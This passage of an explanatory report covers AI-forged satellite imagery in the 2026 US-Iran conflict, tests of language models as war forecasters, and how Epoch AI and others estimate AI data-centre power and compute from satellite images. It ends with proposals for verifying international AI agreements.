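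| Forged image | How fact-checkers exposed it |
|---|---|
| An American radar in Qatar, before and after its destruction | The "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same place; buildings changed shape in the "after" picture, and Google's SynthID tool found a hidden AI watermark |
| Oil fields burning in Qatar | The visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, was still in the corner, and the smoke looked wrong for a picture taken from orbit |
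| A Qatari refinery on fire, from an account using MizarVision's name | The plumes of smoke were near-copies of one another; MizarVision had said in February that any account in its name on X was an impostor |
| An American strike on fighter jets painted on an Iranian runway | The fact-checkers traced the image to Google's AI tools |

The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper close to the Iranian state, posted the fake radar pictures, which drew more than 950,000 views. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers fear such fakes could have real consequences for security.

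These checks worked because the forgers were careless. A watermark helps only if the forger used a tool that adds one, and a search for the original picture succeeds only if the original is public. Software that estimates whether AI made an image is less reliable. One such tool rated the picture of the burning oil fields only 73% likely to be AI-made, although it carried Gemini's watermark, and DW cautions that these tools also flag genuine images.

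All four forgeries supposedly showed attacks that had already happened. A forged picture of a military build-up could do more harm to warning, because a convincing image of bombers on a new airfield might set off a false alarm, and an automated system could spread the alarm before anyone checked where the image came from.

An adversary can also fool the recognition model without faking the picture, for example with a pattern on an aircraft that makes the software overlook it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) covers threats of this kind to satellite analysis. A person who checks the software's alerts can reject a false detection, but is unlikely to look at a picture in which the software found nothing.

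## Language models as forecasters of war

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read thousands of news reports and answer almost any question with a probability. EMBERS needed five specialised models to forecast protests in ten countries, and academic systems need a database of past wars. A language model needs neither. Anyone can ask one whether the United States will bomb Iran next week, but it is much harder to find out whether the answer can be trusted.

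### Forecast or memory

A language model is trained on text that stops at a certain date, known as the training cutoff. A model with a 2025 cutoff was trained on many accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If a researcher gives that model the news from January 2022 and asks whether Russia will invade, it may give a high probability because it has already learned that Russia did. Researchers call this leakage. Telling the model to disregard later events does not solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

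Researchers can avoid this by recording forecasts before the event, or by giving a model whose training cutoff falls before the event only the news available at the time. The second method is quicker, but it easily goes wrong if the model can search the web.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports Google searches for 393 forecasting questions with known answers, restricted to pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one returned page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. One question, opened in October 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. For a question about North Korean missiles, it returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories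 included one about a launch in December 2023.

These leaks made a poor forecaster look good. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, an open model from OpenAI had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read only clean pages, no better than with no pages at all and barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. With pages that leaked heavily, it scored 0.11.

A perfect date filter would still leave some leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google ranks pages from 2022 with today's algorithm, which may favour the stories that later mattered. FutureSearch, which tests AI forecasters on past questions, adds that a model with a later training cutoff has learned more about the surrounding news and can search better, even if its training data include none of the outcomes.

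### Five models on the eve of the attack

The attack on Iran in February 2026 came after the training cutoffs of the leading models, so it offered a rare chance for a fair test. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, picked 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions that later news could answer. At each point, five models received reports from 12 news outlets, dated from 1 February until just before the event in question. There were 158 articles at the first point and 1,787 by the last, too many to fit within the researchers' limit. The researchers asked each question once, and two of them read every answer to find the probability.

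The first point was 27 February, the day before the attack. The table gives the models' probabilities for the three questions at that point, calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Model | The US will strike Iran directly | The US could put sanctions or diplomacy before force | Operation Epic Fury signals a broader conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% | 88% |
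| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% |

All five models rated a strike as likely, giving it an average probability of 81%, and their average Brier score was 0.04. They differed over the Geneva talks. Claude wrote that the build-up had become "a trap of Trump's own making", because he could not withdraw such a force without losing credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress in the talks and treated the force mainly as leverage. On the diplomacy question, the average Brier score was 0.29, worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

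The third question is less useful because it mentioned that a named military operation had been announced, which gave the models a strong hint. The researchers posed each question separately, so the hint did not affect answers to the other two.

Each model's probabilities for a strike and for diplomacy add up to between 126% and 140%. The two can be consistent, since neither question had a deadline and Washington could negotiate one week and bomb the next. But the researchers also asked an open question about how the dispute would probably end. Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick settlement, and GPT-5.4 described a narrow nuclear deal brokered by Oman. A user could therefore have come away expecting war or a deal, depending on which question they asked.

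A probability of 81% with no deadline is a warning of attack but gives no information about timing. It is also close to estimates that were already public. On 21 February, Polymarket traders put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75%, and an adviser to Trump had told Axios that the chance was 90%. The adviser's figure was in the articles that the models read, and Qwen cited it in its reasoning about the second point in time, so the models' confidence partly reflected the news.

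### What the labels mean

Li and colleagues warn against treating their questions as an exam with right and wrong answers. They counted an event as having occurred if it had happened by the time they wrote the paper, in mid-March, which gave every question at least a week. A different cutoff would have changed some labels, and events that had not happened by then could still happen. For example, the models put an average of 82% on Iran withdrawing from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and the researchers scored this as a large error because Iran had not done so by the cutoff.

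Their scoring rule also has a flaw. It gives each answer 1 minus the distance between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 90% for an event that happens earns 0.90. Suppose a forecaster truly believes that an attack has a 70% chance. If the forecaster answers p, the expected score is:

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an answer of 70% earns 0.58 on average, while an answer of 100% earns 0.70. The scoring rule therefore rewards exaggeration, unlike the Brier score, which rewards honest answers. The researchers acknowledge that models with a confident style may have benefited, and advise against using the scores to rank them. The average score across all questions and models was 0.72, while always answering 50% would earn 0.50. Questions about energy and trade averaged 0.79, and those about political signals and the spread of the war averaged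 0.67.

A more serious limitation is the choice of dates. The researchers built their timeline after the war had begun, so every date in it comes from a crisis that ended in war. They did not test the models on 14 January, when no attack followed the alarm at the American base in Qatar, or on 20 February, the day before many trackers expected an attack. A model that put the chance of war at 85% in every crisis would have done well in this study but would raise many false alarms in practice.

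The articles given to the models also seem to have contained later text. At the second point, the models should have had only news from before the strikes of 28 February. Yet Claude answered that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March, and that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases. This is probably because news sites update articles without changing the original date, one of the faults that El Lahib and colleagues found in search results. All five models received the same articles, so the leak could have affected any of them. It probably did not affect the answers for 27 February, because a model that had read about the strikes would have been very unlikely to give diplomacy a 60% chance.

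Some of the archived forecasts can now be checked against events after the study. By 6 March the models mostly expected a fragile pause in the fighting within four to eight weeks, and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The ceasefire came on 8 April, almost five weeks later, and fighting resumed in July.

### Grok's Saturday

The Jerusalem Post (2026) asked four chatbots for the exact day of an American attack and pressed each to be more precise. It published their answers on 25 February, three days before the attack.

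| Chatbot | First answer | After more prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February, depending on the Geneva talks | 28 February again |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Claude | Refused to name a day | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of diplomatic events that could trigger an attack | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |

The attack came on 28 February, and users of the social network X quickly spread the claim that Grok had predicted it. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer. In a follow-up article, The Jerusalem Post called Grok's answer a guess that happened to match.

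Arithmetic supports that view. Suppose that an attack was certain to come in the 14 days from 25 February to 10 March, that every day was equally likely, and that each of the four chatbots named a different day. The chance that one of them would be right is:

4 / 14 ≈ 29%

The chatbots named eight different days between them, counting all three in Gemini's window, which gave a 57% chance that at least one chatbot would be right. Any chatbot that had been right would probably have become famous.

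The talks were due on Thursday 26 February, so Grok's guess of an attack on the first weekend after they failed was sensible. But Grok could hardly have detected a plan for the 28th, because by Axios's account officials were still moving the date that week. Grok's second answer adds little evidence, since it came from the same company's model and relied on much the same news.

Claude's refusal was the best answer to the question as the newspaper asked it. Claude said even the decision-makers did not yet know the day. Polymarket prices that week implied a 3–4% chance for each day, so no forecaster had good reason to put most of the probability on one date. The chatbots named specific days because the newspaper kept asking for them. A better test would ask for a probability for every day in the window and repeat the question in crises that end peacefully.

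### AI systems against expert forecasters

Better evidence comes from contests in which AI systems and skilled people forecast the same events before they happen. The AI systems are often compared with a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One of the main contests is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, says the contest avoids leakage because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer.

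In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. The institute then projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that AI had probably caught up. Systems from Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and a smaller company, Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system combines several models with its own searches for recent news.

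ForecastBench generates its dataset questions automatically from sources such as share prices and ACLED, a database of violent events and protests around the world. It takes its market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and these often concern one-off events. A question about the outbreak of a war would usually be a market question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that dataset questions favour machines, and notes that in April the superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 points to 75.8. Cassi's system has since passed them. The company's *Not So Fast* makes a stronger objection, that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on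 a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price along with each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. This severely limits their use in warning of war. The market price of a strike on Iran by 28 February was 7 cents the day before the attack, and a system that copied it would have been just as wrong.

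Metaculus runs a contest in which ten of its best human forecasters compete against a team of the ten best AI systems. It scores the team of bots against the people as follows, with the result averaged over all questions:

score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome / probability the people gave to it)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the scores for each season. A score of 0 is a tie between the bots and the people, and −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the people did.

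| Season | Score of the AI team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the last one about 94% of the time. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten outscored every bot. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He has been working with a company that makes one such system.

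### Conflict questions

The overall scores mix wars with elections, share prices and company news, so a tie overall could hide a weakness on conflict. Studies that cover only conflict are fewer, and the most detailed one used older models. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, whether deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next month. The models received only the name of the country and the dates. Nemkova scored them with F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

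F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 660 test cases, GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as answering yes every time, and Llama scored 0.374. A simple statistical formula scored 0.402 using 11 figures on recent violence and no information about which country each case concerned.

Both models seem to have based their predictions on the country, regardless of the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language news coverage, including Myanmar, Yemen and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The simple formula caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

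Nemkova then gave the language models counts of violent events for the previous three months. Overall the scores fell, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The counts helped only in the countries with the heaviest news coverage, where both models had done worst. The result may not hold for current models, and the formula had better data because it also used death tolls. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more data will improve a forecast. The same number of incidents can be normal in Myanmar and alarming in South Sudan, so a model needs to account for what is normal in each country.

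Likewise, nobody appears to have shown that adding satellite images or flight tracks improves a language model's forecasts of war. Tests so far rely on text and tables. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), for example, uses 310 cases from five countries at war and gives its models event counts, economic indicators, topics drawn from text and the output of older forecasting software. The models in the Iran study got their information about tankers and carriers from journalists who had already judged them important.

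In a fair test, researchers would ask the same model the same questions every day, with and without the tracking data, and record its answers before the outcomes were known. They would have to include many quiet weeks, because tankers over the Gulf meant much more in February 2026 than in June. They would also have to check the images, since a model that accepts any picture could raise an alarm over a forged one.

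### Dashboards

Many people now encounter AI monitoring through free websites that map conflicts live. These sites are cheap to build, and they advertise their coverage and speed. GroundTruth OSINT groups reports from more than 180 news agencies, official sources and security publications into the day's main events every 15 minutes. Hamer Intelligence Services maps more than 6,000 events in over 130 countries, adds a layer of military flights, and publishes automated briefings and 24-hour forecasts. WAR MAP uses AI to process posts from Telegram and X.

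A site that groups published reports cannot give warning earlier than the first of them. It can save readers time and may show them a local story they would have missed, but it can also make one report look like several. Around the end of August 2026, WAR MAP's front page listed ten key events. Going by their links, five came from a single Telegram channel. Two apparently described the same agreement between Greece and Israel, and another two concerned the same defence pact between Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. A reader who counted each entry as separate evidence would make the mistake that the CIA's master list of events was meant to prevent in 1969.

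Language models that search the web face the same risk if they read these sites alongside the original reports. Li and colleagues kept repeated and syndicated articles in their study material to imitate the news as a real forecaster would find it. They did not test whether the models gave a story more weight because it appeared several times.

Flight and ship layers, by contrast, may show activity that no news story has reported yet. They bring the data to more people, but those people still have to know what normal traffic looks like. Hamer updates its event map every four hours, whereas the burst of betting before the attack on Iran came only about an hour before the first strikes.

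Hamer's 24-hour forecasts could add warning of their own. Anyone can test them by saving each one when it appears, for a year or more, and comparing their accuracy with that of always predicting that tomorrow will be like today.

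## Measuring AI data centres from satellite images

Commercial satellites photograph building sites as easily as army camps, so observers can also use them to follow the construction of AI data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes a map of the largest sites with estimates of their size. A site with a capacity of one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts) draws as much power as about a million American homes, according to the group's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

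AI data centres are large enough to be conspicuous, and they are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven. AI servers also use far more power in the same space than ordinary servers, so their cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside.

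### Finding a site

The group usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then searches satellite images for it. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

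Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside the building.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered in electrical equipment, but in China a building often covers it.

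Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a commercial image with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and a recent one can cost from hundreds of dollars to several thousand.

Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the total is a fair guide to its peak demand. This is becoming less reliable because the largest sites increasingly have much less backup. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and outside the United States there may be no permit online.

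### From fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the group, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue because direct information about a site's power is often missing. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. From a unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, the model estimates how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the power available to the computers, called IT power, and the power of the whole site:

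IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling units must also remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

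One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' capacity in a different unit, 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

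144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The estimate from the image is less than 1% lower. Both figures are for the heat the towers can remove, and the computers inside may be drawing much less power. Cooling capacity is somewhere between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building could support between about 175 and 210 MW of computers.

The next step is the number of chips. Sometimes the owner has announced it. Otherwise the researchers estimate which chips the owner had recently bought, assume that they went into use about three months after the sale, and calculate:

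chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other hardware in the same servers, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computer equipment on the site. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74.

Chips differ widely in speed, so the last step converts them to a common unit. A site's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, that would match its peak performance. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, the format that most large training runs use:

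H100e = chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has an estimated IT power of 369 MW and probably contains Nvidia's B200 chips. In GB200 servers, a B200 draws up to 1,200 watts and performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

369,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 177,000 chips

177,000 × 5 / 1.979 ≈ 447,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gives 446,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that the software for Chinese chips is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's, so a site full of Chinese chips may be less useful for training a model than an Nvidia site with the same H100e.

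### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because buyers can run the same equipment in different ways. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggested that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so for an estimate of 300 MW, the true figure would be between about 214 and 420 MW four times out of five.

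The range of 77–118% probably makes the method look a little more accurate than it is. The researchers tuned the model using the reference data, which reduced the largest error. The sites with reference values also belong to owners who disclose a good deal, so they may not be typical.

Combining sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the group had six estimates based on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the group settled on 147 MW.

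The worst published mistake came from misidentifying the equipment. At Fairwater the researchers applied their model of evaporative cooling towers to large fans that turned out to belong to air-cooled condensers. The model gave 1.5 GW, about four times the present estimate for the building, because a cooling tower evaporates water and so removes much more heat per fan than an air-cooled condenser. The researchers became suspicious because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but this kind of check would easily miss an error of 50%.

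### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are most useful for testing a specific claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The company announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground and a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and by late August the steel was at most nearly complete. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

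The study's other case is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The local campaigners who commissioned the flight did not need to estimate anything, because the turbines were large enough to count and the permit gave the legal number.

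In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, Musk's second Memphis site, to reach 1 GW of total power in February 2026. Musk announced in January that it had already done so. But Epoch AI's latest images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported, and Epoch AI moved its forecast to May.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now estimates that the site had 490 MW of IT power on 6 April and 946 MW by 15 June. Its total power, including cooling and other overheads, must have passed 1 GW between those dates. The May forecast was therefore about right, the November one was at least two months too early, and Musk's announcement was wrong by a similar margin. The June figure comes from a company filing, which implied at least 830 MW for the AI servers alone. Separate calculations gave about 850 MW of IT power from the cooling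 units and about 900 MW from the gas turbines, close enough to make the filing believable.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

In China, researchers have fewer permits and company filings to check their images against. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the Inner Mongolia campus of Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, as one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips and left them out, although an estimate based on floor space would have included them.

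Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Three of them were running by August 2026. The researchers estimate that these three contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's chip sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. Together these chips amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

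Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives lower power figures, 170 MW now and 216 MW once the fourth building opens. The difference seems to come from empty racks. Occupancy in the Horinger area is reportedly about 76%, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW.

The table compares Horinger with the two American sites, using Epoch AI's estimates. The last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | From land clearing to first operation | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
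|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 20 months, from October 2023 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | About 480 |
| Fairwater | 33 months, from July 2023 | 369 MW | 446,000 H100e | About 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | 8 months, from February 2025 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | About 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Even at the top of the 90% interval, the share would be only 13%, so Horinger would still have far less capacity. The estimate depends on the assumption that the chips are Huawei's. If the same three buildings contained Nvidia's B200s, their 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, and the roofs would look the same. This difference of a factor of about 2.5 is larger than most of the errors in estimating power from fans.

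The intervals in the second column are long compared with the 11 days between the fighters crossing the Atlantic and the attack on Iran. However, they overstate the lead time, because cleared land could become a warehouse, and an observer in the first weeks needs an announcement or a permit to know what the site is for. Colossus 2 was quick partly because the site already had a building.

### Signs that a site is running

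A finished building may stand empty for months while its owner waits for chips or electricity, so the Horinger researchers looked for signs that the computers were on. One image showed what seemed to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the turning blades move in between. Cars parked outside were a weaker sign.

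Infrared cameras can measure heat directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its chips and cooling run around the clock, so its temperature hardly changes over the day. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows which chillers and transformers at a large site in Rockdale, Texas, were warm and which were dormant.

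SatVu advertised the picture as evidence of near-real-time activity, but it was probably about two years old. The company's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*. Its second began commercial operations in June 2026 (SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026)). According to SatVu's *First Light, Real Insight*, an early image showed a Cuban refinery working before anyone had publicly acknowledged its restart.

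The Rockdale site, a bitcoin mine, also illustrates a limit of thermal images. Its computers give off heat, its chillers run and its substation carries a heavy load, much as they would at an AI site. A regulator can see from a thermal image that a building is busy, but not what its computers are calculating.

Pollution is another sign when a site generates its own power from gas. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour, in patches of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The study detected rising emissions from the gas plant that serves Colossus 2, about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre, as the number of turbines grew to 69 by August 2026. The emissions were far higher than the permit would suggest. This method would miss a data centre that takes its power from the grid, as most do.

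A site that is clearly running may still be below full power. Epoch AI says data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Estimates from fans therefore give the most power a site could use.

### What the images leave out

On 3 December 2026 the group estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 it covered about 15%, with 13 sites, all in the United States. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total, which the group estimates from chip sales. The coverage figure is something like recall for warnings, but much of the missing capacity is absent because of how the group selects sites, not because the sites are undiscovered. The group mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the biggest, although it accepts smaller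 ones outside the United States.

Smaller sites are the main gap, even without deliberate concealment. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the total. A single 100 MW site as efficient as Fairwater or Colossus 2 would hold roughly 100,000 H100e, about as much as the world's leading data centres had in mid-2024. Because hardware has shrunk, that much computing power now fits into a building that few people would notice.

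Smaller data centres are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes software that one researcher trained to recognise data centres in satellite images. It missed four, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 MW. According to the study, 10,000 H100 chips give off about 10 MW of heat, so the largest data centre it missed could have held only about 3,000.

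The model also fails for some large buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but for now they need company statements or permits to estimate such a building's capacity.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The later work answers part of this objection, because cooling equipment gives a usable estimate of power. Observers still need sales records and company statements to identify the type of chip, and they need the type to estimate the number. If they distrust those sources, they can estimate only the power.

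Satellite images also mostly can't show who uses the chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from others, and the contracts for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of Fairwater. It knows that Anthropic uses Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's company, because of a public agreement that took effect in June 2026. Satellite images from that month show chillers, turbines and a half-finished roof, which would have looked the same with a different tenant.

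The images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one, since both keep the chips and fans running. Military warning has a similar gap between capability and intention. A count of cooling towers can show that a company or a state has enough chips for a very large training run, but not whether it has started one or what it is training the model to do.

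## Could public monitoring reveal a dangerous or hidden AI project?

No international treaty limits AI development yet, so there is no record of hits and false alarms for covert AI projects, which their owners hide from other states or the public, especially in breach of an agreement. But several groups of researchers have proposed ways for governments to check compliance with such a treaty. These proposals show what observers would have to find and how much of it they could find from public information.

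### Four things to look for

A treaty might ban unregistered data centres, training runs above a certain size, or particular kinds of research. The public might also want to know about a sudden gain in AI ability inside a known company, even though it would break no rule. The table lists the public signals each of these could produce.

| Target | Possible public signals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
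| Secret data centre | Construction, cooling equipment, power supply, chip shipments | Small sites; what a busy site is computing |
| Forbidden training run | A leak, or the release of the finished model | The run itself |
| Restricted research | Publications, hiring, conferences, leaks | Small experiments that nobody publishes |
| Sudden gain inside a known company | Product releases, incident reports, leaks, figures the company publishes | Models that only the company's staff use |

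A forbidden training run in a known data centre produces no distinctive public signal while it is under way, because training and ordinary use look the same in images. Outsiders would have to wait for a leak or the finished model.

Restricted research is nearly as hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study finding that about half of the technical advances behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a group trying to overtake the leading companies would need bigger tests, which are easier to notice.

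The other signals are weak on their own. Companies hire AI researchers for many reasons, and they publish incident reports after the event, when they choose to. Chip shipments would be more informative. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a region importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need would probably have an undeclared one. But customs agencies hold the detailed records, and the public usually sees only totals.

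### What the proposals ask of satellites

Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. Five need little or no access to the suspected country: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and two use chips that report their own location or activity.

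Later proposals examine how the checks would fit together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and about trust between states. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for policing research.

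| Proposal | Role of satellites and open sources | What it relies on more |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | One of ten methods, usable without consent | A combination of methods that cover one another's gaps |
| Baker and colleagues | "Less robust" supplements | Chip security features, monitoring devices, staff and intelligence agencies |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Watching data centres as well as chips | Tracking chips and their supply chain |
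| Harack and colleagues | Showing the "broad shape" of a state's activity and deterring false declarations | Checks inside data centres, with the owner's cooperation |
| Scher | Catching rule-breakers who make no effort to hide | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

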